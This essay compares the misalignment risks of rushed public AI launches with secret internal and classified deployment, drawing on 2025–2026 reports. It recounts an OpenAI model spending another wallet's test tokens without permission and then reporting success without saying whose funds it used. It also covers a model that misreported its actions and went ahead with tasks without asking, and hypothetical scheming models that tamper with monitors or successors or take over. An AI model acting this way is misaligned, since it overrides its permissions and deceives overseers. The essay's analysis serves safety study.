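# Public product launches and classified internal use as forms of unsafe AI deployment

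## Public launches, classified use and how to compare their risk

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They converse, write code and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These companies sell their models to the public, use them for their own work and supply them to governments, including the US armed forces. The setting in which a model is used matters for safety because it determines who can notice when the model goes wrong and what the model can reach when it does.

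Commercial pressure leads companies to release models to the public early, perhaps before they understand them well, but users, journalists and outside researchers can see how those models behave. Rivalry between states leads to the use of capable models in military, intelligence and research work that outsiders cannot observe. AI safety researchers disagree about which pattern carries the greater risk from misaligned AI, and comparing the two requires carefully defined terms.

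An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals or follows rules other than those its developers or users intended. For example, someone asks a coding assistant to repair a program that fails its tests, and the assistant edits the tests instead. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) describes a documented case. In June 2026, an OpenAI research model was assigned to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. OpenAI had given it no funded wallet and did not allow it to spend from any it found. When the work stalled, the model wrote a script that derived accounts from recovery phrases common among developers, checked 362 addresses and spent the test currency it found in one of them. It then reported success without mentioning whose funds it had used. The tokens had no real-world value. OpenAI discovered the incident three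 months later.

Misuse means that a person uses an AI system to cause harm, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write emails in the name of a bank. The system may be following its instructions perfectly. Nobody told OpenAI's model to take someone else's tokens, so that case counts as misalignment. The distinction is less clear when developers and users want different things. In early 2026, Anthropic executives told US military officials that they did not want their technology to target weapons autonomously or conduct domestic surveillance, according to iTnews' *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks*. A model that refused such a task would follow its developer's intentions but not its user's. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that whose intentions count depends on context, and that they may be those of developers,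 users, a community or society as a whole. Misalignment is clearest when neither the developer nor the user wanted what the model did, as with the tokens.

Deployment means putting an AI system to real work, whether or not the public can use it. A shop that adds a chatbot to its website deploys it, and so does an AI company whose engineers let an unreleased model write code on company servers. Safety practice has been slow to address internal use. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, criticised companies for centring their safety policies on tests before public launch. Even before launch, thieves can steal a model, employees can misuse it, and a misaligned model can sabotage the research it is helping with. By August 2026 OpenAI, a leading developer, agreed at least in part, acknowledging in *Pacing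 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

### From training to public launch

According to Bengio and colleagues, developers first pre-train a model by running billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through it, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, they reward the outputs they want and penalise others. The model can become misaligned at this stage because developers may reward something that only resembles what they want, or because the model may draw the wrong lesson from good examples. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Before the coin was moved, nobody could have told by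 watching whether the agent's goal was to collect the coin or to reach that spot.

In-house use usually comes next. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never release some of them. In-house models often have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the versions customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and systems that can change experimental code or launch training runs. Companies accept this because the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers.

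Researchers define internal deployment in two ways. Stix and colleagues, like Kwon and Casper, use the term only for models that the developer alone can access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that does "privileged tasks" inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. This broader definition has merit because a company can keep using a model internally after launch, and its internal copy may keep permissions that customers don't receive.

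Restricted release opens the model to a chosen list of outside organisations. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a restricted release on 5 November 2026, when OpenAI offered a small group of vetted customers a model built to find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos in a similar way earlier that year. A public launch opens a model to anyone who signs up or pays. OpenAI says it rolled out GPT-6 globally in ChatGPT on 7 October 2026. Findings at one stage can change the terms of the next. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, says evaluations convinced the company that its Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, with no person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards as a result.

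Governments can get involved at several points along this path, the earliest being review before launch. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* summarises an executive order of 2 June 2026 under which the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers voluntarily submit those models for independent review before public release. This review gives officials early notice of what a model can do, but it is not yet government use.

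Use for actual work tends to follow a model's public launch. In January 2026, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy memo. One of its targets is for the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Some models then move onto classified networks. In February 2026, iTnews reported that only Anthropic's model was available there, through third parties. By September, officials were moving classified AI work to other suppliers and had begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

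A government can also develop its own version of a commercial model. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a March 2026 plan to train a copy of a commercial model on classified material inside accredited data centres. Until then, models could read such material but not train on it. The public would never try the resulting version. Stix and colleagues mention a more distant possibility, in which AI companies merge with government projects or come under partial state control.

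### Who is pushing, and who can see

Competition for customers drives unsafe public launches. Bengio and colleagues observe that the pace of development can pressure companies to put speed ahead of risk management. But as Kwon and Casper explain, a public launch also produces information that does not depend on what the company chooses to disclose, through user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors.

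States, like companies, rush to deploy AI, in their case for fear of falling behind a rival. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as telling commanders in a January memo that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In the same memo, the Department of War (2026) orders its branches to deliver catalogues of their data and the means of accessing it, at all classification levels, so that AI systems can use it.

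Each pattern combines two questions that can be answered separately: who is pushing for deployment, and who can see the result. For example, a company may have commercial reasons to keep its best model to itself. Stix and colleagues argue that AI researchers are the scarcest labour an AI company has, so a company that automates their work can pull further ahead of its competitors, and may cut back on outside releases to protect the lead. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a recent instance of in-house use. A few people inside the company had been using a model trained for long-running tasks when it failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring, and then restored limited use.

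States sometimes deploy AI openly. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that the Pentagon had added an OpenAI product to its list of tools for unclassified work. TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* describes the product, ChatGPT Mil, as a day-to-day assistant.

| | Outsiders can see | Only insiders can see |
|---|---|---|
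| **The market pushes** | GPT-6 in ChatGPT, on global roll-out from October 2026 (OpenAI) | A long-running model in limited in-house use, which outsiders could read about once the company published its account in July 2026 (OpenAI) |
| **A state pushes** | ChatGPT Mil for unclassified work, announced in August 2026 (Tucker) | Claude on US classified networks, of the kind that handle mission planning or weapons targeting, early 2026 (iTnews) |

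The columns mark the ends of a scale. Everyone can know that ChatGPT Mil exists, but only military staff see its answers. Restricted release gives access to a few outside organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced another arrangement, in which outside research groups, including METR and Apollo Research, examine models and monitoring systems on the company's premises.

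The table is useful because arguments about the two patterns often depend on just one of its dimensions. If secrecy makes classified use dangerous, a company's hidden in-house use shares that danger, even with no military or intelligence agency involved. Similarly, a military that adopts new models within 30 days has the same problem as a public launch if the problem is haste.

### Three factors in the risk

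Misalignment causes lasting harm only if three things happen. The system in use has to be misaligned, which has some chance (a). The fault then has to go uncorrected, because nobody notices or nobody acts, until the system is able to do lasting harm (b). The system then has to do such harm (c). Lasting harm means harm that people cannot reverse by patching the model or switching it off, such as deaths from a strike on the wrong target. OpenAI's wallet incident met only some of these conditions. The fault went unnoticed for three months, but the model could do little damage because the test tokens were worthless.

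If (b) is the chance given that the system is misaligned, and (c) the chance given both earlier steps, the three multiply:

risk = a × b × c

The numbers below are invented. They reflect the assumptions that commercial haste makes a launched model somewhat more likely to be misaligned, that secrecy makes a fault much more likely to go uncorrected, and, for now, that (c) is the same in both settings.

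| Invented case | (a) | (b) | (c) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public launch | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Classified use | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.014 |
| Public launch with a higher (c) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.018 |

In the first two rows, classified use is more than twice as risky as the public launch. If the launched model's many users and connections to other software give it more openings for lasting harm, raising its (c) to 0.3, its risk triples and exceeds that of classified use. The two risks are equal when the launched model's (c) is about 0.23.

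Ranking the patterns requires only rough ratios between their factors, not the absolute chance of disaster, which nobody knows. In this example, classified use has two thirds of the public launch's (a) and three and a half times its (b), so it is 2.3 times as risky if (c) is equal. If the public launch's (c) is more than 2.3 times that of classified use, the public launch is riskier.

Multiplying the factors leaves out parts of the risk. It counts lasting harm as a yes-or-no event, so a disaster that kills a hundred people counts the same as one that kills millions, whereas Bengio and colleagues define risk by both probability and severity. It describes a single system, so a company that launches ten models takes that chance ten times. It also excludes misuse and theft. The factors affect each other over time, too. Kwon and Casper note that companies often make real improvements once problems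 become visible, so good detection in one model, meaning a low (b), can lower (a) in the next.

The dispute over where a misaligned system could do lasting harm is mainly about (c). Bengio and colleagues name three features of a system's surroundings that affect (c): how critical the systems it works with are, what channels it has for affecting the world, and which actions it is permitted to take. These features also affect (b), because giving a model wide permissions from the start leaves little time for correction. Other disputes about (b) concern whether public use uncovers misalignment in time, whether AI companies notice it in their in-house systems, and whether armed forces and intelligence agencies catch it in theirs. The camps disagree more directly about (a). Those who most fear rushed launches argue that haste raises it, while those who think neither pattern can be ranked as riskier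 reply that both use the same models, with much the same faults.

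## The case that hidden use is the greater danger

Some researchers fear hidden use more than rushed launches, mainly because AI companies use unreleased models to help build the next ones. A misaligned model that writes training code could do more harm than a misaligned shopping assistant that spoils an order, because it could affect every model that comes after it, and few people outside the company would have a chance to notice. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that new models often help with AI research in-house before the public can use them.

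### A few dozen judges

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a forecasting group, makes this argument in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best human specialists at every cognitive task. He thinks there is a good chance that someone will train one by the end of the decade, and that its existence will at first be a closely guarded secret.

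His argument starts with the internal-public gap, the time between when a new capability first exists inside a company and when the public hears of it. Kokotajlo guesses that this is typically three to nine months. The few cases on record are in or above that range. According to Stix and colleagues, OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, and kept Voice Engine, which generates speech, for more than a year. The gap may since have become more important. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than anything they have released. Her more than two dozen sources, all unnamed, did not estimate the lead in months.

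Kokotajlo expects company leaders to keep the secret for longer as the stakes rise, because they would fear a public backlash, competitors who race harder to catch up, and opponents who might shut the project down. Automated AI research also needs fewer people, so fewer people can leak. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) adds that a launch takes a lot of work that doesn't help research, such as building misuse filters, dealing with lawyers and teaching the model to design slides. He also points out that if models start to improve twice as fast, a six-month gap between internal and public models will conceal what used to be a year of progress.

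During those months, Kokotajlo argues, only a few dozen people would be responsible for making the system trustworthy and checking whether it is. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. He imagines engineers proposing a redesign that would let them monitor the system's high-level thoughts. The redesign would take a lot of time and money, produce a weaker system, and perhaps not work. The leaders could easily conclude that the system probably isn't thinking anything terrible anyway. They would also have approved the existing safety methods, which would give them a reason to believe those methods work.

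There is already some sign of this problem. Employees at several leading AI companies told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the unreleased models feared that companies would put profit ahead of safety. Worried staff are more likely to talk to a reporter, so these accounts don't prove the executives wrong. But they mean that a company's decisions can go against its employees' warnings, as Kokotajlo predicts, while the public can't judge who is right.

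The last step concerns failures that the system itself conceals. Kokotajlo compares AI development with SpaceX's test launches. The company's engineers understand the physics and simulate each flight in detail, but their rocket still blows up, and they find the mistake and try again. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a training process will produce, and their methods for examining a trained model are immature. More importantly, some misaligned systems might try to stop people from finding their faults, which a rocket doesn't do. If such a system is more capable than its overseers and has wide permissions, a single concealed failure could be catastrophic, and Kokotajlo expects hurried development to produce at least a few.

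He concludes that secret development will most likely produce misaligned superhuman systems that the people in charge believe are aligned. His estimates include 15% for a system that has swapped some of its intended goals for others and another 15% for one whose good goals fail in unfamiliar conditions. The full set of estimates adds up to 95% and refers to types of outcome that his list doesn't define, so the numbers are best read as a rough guess.

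Of the three factors, secrecy mainly raises (b), the chance that a fault goes uncorrected. This reasoning has a gap, because a system clever enough to hide its goals from the people who trained it may also be able to hide them from the public. Openness helps only if outsiders bring something insiders lack, whether a wider range of tasks, new methods, or no stake in the answer. Kokotajlo thinks they would bring all of these, and estimates that openness would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower on the problem. How much ordinary public use contributes is a separate empirical question.

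### The Manhattan Project and the race with rivals

The obvious objection is that openness shows competitors and hostile states how far ahead the leader is, so they speed up and take less care. Kokotajlo used to believe this, and expected openness to produce an intense race won by someone who cut corners on safety or used AGI aggressively to seize power. He now thinks the race is happening anyway. If rivals are already going about as fast as they can, an announcement can't speed them up much.

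Kokotajlo supports this with a comparison to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. On his account, its leaders worked hard to hide it from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, yet Stalin ended up knowing more about it than American legislators did. Kokotajlo expects the Chinese leadership to find out about a secret AGI project in the same way, whatever the American public is told. If so, secrecy would mainly hide the project from the people who could restrain it.

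One project from the 1940s isn't enough evidence of how often secrecy works like this. Kokotajlo accepts that knowing a rival has a system is different from having it. He used to think of openness as a single scale from secrecy to publishing a model's code and weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. He now favours a compromise in which the public knows what the latest systems can do and scientists can study them and criticise the company's safety arguments, but terrorists still can't get the weights. He argues that most of what this would reveal to Beijing is either already known there or wouldn't help in building a faster system.

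Kokotajlo also makes a second comparison with the Manhattan Project. Some of its physicists worried that the first test would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They did calculations, argued for a while and decided that the test was safe. Kokotajlo expects an AGI project to face disputes with equally high stakes, but to settle them with fewer calculations and more speculation. This comparison seems better than the first, because a small, closed group can answer a question safely when it has a good theory to work from, and nobody has such a theory for the goals of an AI system.

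Worry about concentration of power also changed Kokotajlo's mind. He had hoped that good people would get to AGI first, but now thinks that even good people would be tempted to abuse that much power. This is a reason to oppose secrecy even if every system is perfectly aligned, so it has no bearing on whether public launches or hidden internal use carry more risk from misalignment.

### Why checks at launch may come too late

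*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from about June 2026 on another AI Futures blog, argues that requiring each model to pass a safety test before launch puts the check at the wrong stage. It describes AI development as a loop in which a company uses a model in-house to help build a more capable one, then launches the new model. If the new model wants to take over and is able to, it does. If not, the company uses it in-house to help build the next one.

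The post takes its example from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which the catastrophe follows a public launch but has an earlier cause. A misaligned model that controls AI research could build a successor that shares its aims, so the goals of the model that can take over depend on the model that did the research. This assumes that traits can pass from one model to the next, which experiments can test. In the scenario, a system called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, when an inspection would be years too late. The scenario illustrates the order of events but isn't evidence that they will happen.

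*Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that a system would need to be more capable to take over from inside a company than from a public launch. In the terms used earlier, launching raises (c). But the paper doubts that any company would permanently refrain from launching a system that might take over. The system might appear safe when it isn't, or outmanoeuvre its opponents in the political struggle over its release. Competition would create enormous pressure to use it, and even if the company resisted, the system might escape or someone might steal it. These reasons apply to systems far beyond human ability in at least some fields, and are much weaker for a model that is useful in research but no match for the people running the company.

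Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, places the danger even earlier. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, as writing that a smart misaligned model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already". Apollo's 2025 report, by Stix and colleagues, explains how this might happen through scheming, in which a system covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals. A company might unknowingly give a scheming model the job of AI researcher. The model would need a lot of computing power for its experiments, and could write code faster than engineers can read it. It might also have permission to change the training of its successors, or the tools that monitor it. It could build up resources this way until nobody could control it.

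Unlike Kokotajlo's story, this one doesn't require leaders who dismiss warnings, since there may be none. Stix and colleagues add that companies have less reason to prevent it. A firm invests in the safety of its products because its customers and reputation depend on them, and those pressures are weaker for a tool that only its employees use. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they had no public evidence of what permissions in-house models had in 2025, so the pathway was hypothetical.

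If the goals get fixed during the research stage, then delaying the launch while research continues only widens the gap between internal and public models. *Beware delaying public deployment* therefore advises against delaying launches unless the company also slows development and in-house use. It raises concerns even about laws that safety advocates support, such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a risk report before they launch a frontier model. However, it expresses little confidence that such laws do net harm, and it acknowledges that delaying a launch might be a first step towards delaying in-house use.

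The objection about rivals applies more strongly to this advice, because a launch gives competitors more than a description of the model. They can use the model for their own research or train their models on its answers. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this plausibly the biggest downside of its position, because it shortens the time until dangerous systems arrive and leaves the leading company less room for caution. It guesses that the benefits are greater, without estimating either side, and suggests that companies could block the use of public models for advanced AI research. Patel would accept a similar restriction. Such a filter could also block some of the outside safety researchers whose help is a main reason for launching, a problem that neither the paper nor Patel discusses at length.

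### Studying a model before anyone else gets it

Defenders of in-house use say it gives a company time to understand a model before outsiders get hold of it. In AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney worry about hidden models but agree that months of testing before a launch are a good thing. They suggest treating that time as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms could use the newest models to find and patch flaws before attackers have models as good.

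*Beware delaying public deployment* partly accepts this point, but argues that a company could study a new model in lower-stakes work than AI research. It would prefer that models able to nearly or fully automate that research be launched publicly before they are used for it. Patel would make this a rule, barring any model from helping to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. Companies could still take as long as they needed to test the model and build safeguards before launch. Both sides therefore accept in-house testing, but disagree about whether the model should do AI research in the meantime.

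Patel also answers those who say the best models are too dangerous to launch at all. If a company can't trust a model with the public, he argues, it certainly shouldn't trust the model to build a more powerful one. He compares this to deciding that a dog is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby. An Anthropic spokesperson went partway towards this view, telling Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

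The strength of the argument depends on why the company is holding the model back. If the company suspects that the model is misaligned, Patel is surely right. But it might only be worried that a determined outsider could trick the model into helping with a biological weapon. Vetted employees are unlikely to try that, and a model that can be tricked needn't have goals of its own. Patel replies that monitors too weak to catch a model helping with a weapon can't be relied on to catch a group of rogue AI agents in a data centre. That is a fair point about monitors, but it doesn't show that a model that is easy to misuse is also likely to sabotage its successor.

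### Criminals and thieves

The case for hidden use looks strongest on misuse, since criminals can't use a model that the company hasn't released. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts this for the near term. It says the effect of delay on misuse is unclear over roughly one to five years, because gradual launches show people the risks and let more defenders prepare. In the long run, it argues, delay probably makes misuse worse, because the outcome will depend on how well society has handled AI as a whole. It adds that biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a company can train its models to refuse to help with them without hindering defenders.

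Companies might limit misuse better, as the post acknowledges, by keeping their public models well behind the best ones and letting defenders use the best ones first. But that would take discipline and a great deal of money, and society would be less ready if a company later launched a much stronger model all at once. The post also describes the risk of catastrophe from models at the level of Claude Mythos as quite low. What OpenAI learned about Astra's hacking ability a few months later gives some reason to revisit that judgement for newer models.

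Hiding a model doesn't prevent all misuse, however, because thieves can take the weights for as long as the company keeps them. Withdrawing the model from sale or ending its use in-house removes only the risk from that use. METR builds much of its case on this point. Crash tests make sense for cars because the main danger is to the people who buy them, whereas a powerful AI model can harm people who have never used it, simply because it exists. METR therefore compares AI developers to laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, which have to take strong security measures long before there is any product.

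METR also argues on grounds of fairness that if companies impose risks on the public, the public deserves to know what they are doing about those risks and to have independent experts check it. It gives the example of image generation, where people are harder to fool if they know that a model can produce photorealistic pictures of anything, because they can then be suspicious of pictures. METR still regards tests before launch as probably necessary, and it grants that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection from thieves.

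Acharya and Delaney treat the same problem as one of national security. A foreign state that wants to lead in AI has to steal models while they are still in-house, because public ones are months old. Their essay lists security lapses, including a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and a US government staffer who accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in 2025. Saboteurs could use the same openings to corrupt a model during development, and the corruption might then spread to later models. They argue that market pressure won't fix this, because the best security is expensive and slows research down.

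Much of this shows that unreleased models need better protection, but not that launching them would be safer. Thieves can steal the weights of a public model too, and theft leads mainly to misuse. Sabotage is more relevant here because it can leave a company with a model that pursues goals its developers never intended.

### Who would get to look

These authors agree that too few people can see what happens in-house, but disagree about who else should be able to. Kokotajlo, who wants the most openness, proposes that executives promise never to train AGI in secret. Once a model reached certain benchmark scores, the company would have to publish the best results of its in-house systems. It would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it still used internally, and publish a safety case, a reasoned explanation of why it isn't endangering the public. Employees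 could criticise the safety case online without asking permission. The same small group would still make the decisions, but many more people could challenge them. Kokotajlo says he is less sure of these proposals than of the argument behind them.

Stix and colleagues would share information with far fewer people. They want companies to test for scheming before using models in-house, set up a board and a team to oversee that use, and share the details with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. Acharya and Delaney also want the government to learn more about in-house models, and suggest security clearances for key employees where models affect national security. These measures protect secrets from rivals, but they also leave the judgment to a small number of people, which was Kokotajlo's original complaint. METR takes a position in between, favoring published policies, disclosure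 of dangerous capabilities (though not necessarily immediately) and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

By late 2026 a leading developer had adopted part of this programme. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is more optimistic than the AI Futures writers and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. He also wants companies to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has begun with an experimental 14-day wait. Patel's rule would make the model public during the wait, while Amodei's would give the company time to find faults but wouldn't add any new observers.

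The wait may not gain much time, either. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, AI Futures' Eli Lifland (2026) estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days with every new model from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that waiting 14 days would delay it by about two weeks. Both figures are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty. Lifland welcomes the idea but thinks that very low risk would require many years of slower progress. Outsiders also cannot check whether Anthropic keeps to its 14 days, as *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects. The rule also exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

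Outside evaluators are supposed to fill that gap, but the first attempt at OpenAI soon led to a dispute over access. In early December 2026, Alex Meinke of Apollo Research said that OpenAI wasn't giving evaluators the access it had promised and had limited the assessment to part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access, which was only initial. He said evaluators could see the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts and monitoring systems, and could ask for more. Neither man publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused, so it is hard to say who is right.

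Apollo's task at OpenAI bears closely on the case against hidden use. Among other things, it has to check whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers and whether any tried to do so during in-house use. Infobae reports that Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, expects Apollo to have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. If that happens, bringing in outside experts will have done little to lower (b).

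### From company secrecy to state secrecy

Nearly all of this is about companies. Stix and colleagues say in a footnote that many of their concerns would remain if AI companies merged with government projects, but they don't pursue the point. Some of the arguments apply to government projects better than others do.

The argument about a few dozen judges applies almost unchanged to states, and may even be stronger there. Official secrecy limits who may see a system, and commanders under pressure to move fast have reasons to dismiss a warning. Kokotajlo expects a secretive company to bring the president in early, because a president who already shares the secret will regard a whistleblower as a traitor. The White House could then help to prevent leaks or discredit them. It would also hesitate to consult outside experts, since each one might leak. A project that began inside the government would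 have all of these features from the start.

The argument about successors applies only where a classified system helps to build later ones. On this view, the worst case would be a government laboratory that automated AI research in secret, because it would have the dangers of in-house use with even fewer people watching. Most of the classified systems described so far do other work, such as helping to plan missions or select targets. Their mistakes can do terrible harm, but they don't train the next model, so any lasting harm would come from what they did in those jobs.

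Unlike in-house use, military use has tended to follow a public launch, so the public has usually had some chance to find faults in the same model or a similar one. That helps less with versions that the armed forces have adapted. Armed forces don't have commercial reasons for secrecy, such as the cost of preparing a product, but they still couldn't open a model trained on state secrets to a 90-day public trial.

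State secrecy also makes it harder to slow down. Lifland thinks the United States can't make the risk very small by itself, because its lead over China is too short for the years of caution he believes are necessary, so he wants an international agreement. Amodei has also argued for coordination with China, and NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports his view that agreements with authoritarian governments must address the risk of secret non-compliance. A government that hides its most capable systems makes that condition harder to meet, even if the systems are well aligned, because its rival can't tell whether it has stopped.

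## The case that rushed public launches are the greater danger

Other researchers worry most about a model's public release. Until then, only employees use it, on systems the company controls. Release opens it to millions of strangers, many of whom connect it to their email, their employer's code or their payment accounts. If the model is misaligned, all of them are exposed at once. The company may also have chosen the release date because of a rival's product, before its own tests had established much about the model's safety.

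People with different positions on AGI hold this view. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, thinks nobody should build AGI until people can definitely control it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the US government will have to take charge of building it. Both distrust companies that are under pressure to keep up with their competitors.

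### Less time to test

A test before launch lowers the risk only if the company has time to act on the result. Testers have to try the model on long and unusual tasks and work out why it misbehaved. The company then has to retrain the model and test it again, since retraining can cause new faults. When training overruns and the launch date doesn't change, these are the easiest steps to shorten. Shortening them raises (a), the chance that the system in use is misaligned.

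The best-known evidence is a Financial Times report, summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months with GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week with newer models, as OpenAI raced to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, who also said that testing had fewer resources and was less thorough.

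Eight sources are a good number for a story of this kind, though testers usually want more time than they get. Some of the drop in testing time may reflect smaller updates or faster, automated tests. Testers had six months with GPT-4, but Stix and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, count what seems to be the same period as a gap between internal use and public release.

Releasing a model before its safety report is another sign of haste. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card, which describes a model's tests and known limits, about three weeks later. A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late, but until it appears, customers have to trust what the company says about the tests. OpenAI did better in late 2026, when it published its *Safety overview* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day their models launched, though outsiders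 still had no time to object before the launch.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it is to judge haste from dates alone. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its tests and paused in-house work that fell short of stricter security rules. It confirmed the critical rating on 1 September and began the launch two days later. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) says businesses got access first so that they could fix vulnerabilities. A reader worried about haste could point to the two days between the rating and the launch, and OpenAI could answer that it had spent nearly four weeks preparing for that rating.

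### One company's launch is another's deadline

Each launch also puts pressure on competitors. A company whose model now looks old may lose customers and investors, so it has a reason to bring its next launch forward, which puts the first company under the same pressure. This cycle can continue without any company being reckless, because each is responding to the others.

Anthropic's safety policy shows how competition can affect a company that had promised to resist it. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). There is a case for this, because a careful company that pauses may leave the frontier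 to careless ones. But if every leading company adopted the same condition and all were roughly level, none would pause. Because the pledge covered development as well as launches, its removal is evidence of competitive haste in internal work as well as in public launches.

The two companies' positions had partly reversed by August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some work on its models, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. OpenAI paused even though it was a bad time to fall behind. Axios pointed out that the pause could put the companies on different release schedules while both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

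A clearer test came on 28 September, the day before OpenAI's developer conference, when the company confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The model was meant for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, but it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests it had deceived people more than its predecessor did, sometimes giving a false account of what it had or hadn't done (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

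These are faults of misalignment, and the tests caught them before any customer encountered them. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* attributes them partly to OpenAI's reduction of the model's "laziness", its tendency to give up on hard tasks. OpenAI had to weigh the added persistence against the risk that the model would exceed what users had authorised. Customers pay for persistence, so commercial pressure can shape a model's faults long before anyone sets a launch date.

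The decision shows that a company can hold back a launch because of a bad test result, but not that it will when it would lose a lot of money by doing so. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so OpenAI gave up an update but could still sell its best product. The faults also gave it a commercial reason to hold the update back, because a firm that hires an AI agent to do its accounts doesn't want one that exceeds its permissions and then misreports what it did. A company would find it much harder to hold back a model with a fault that customers never notice, or even like.

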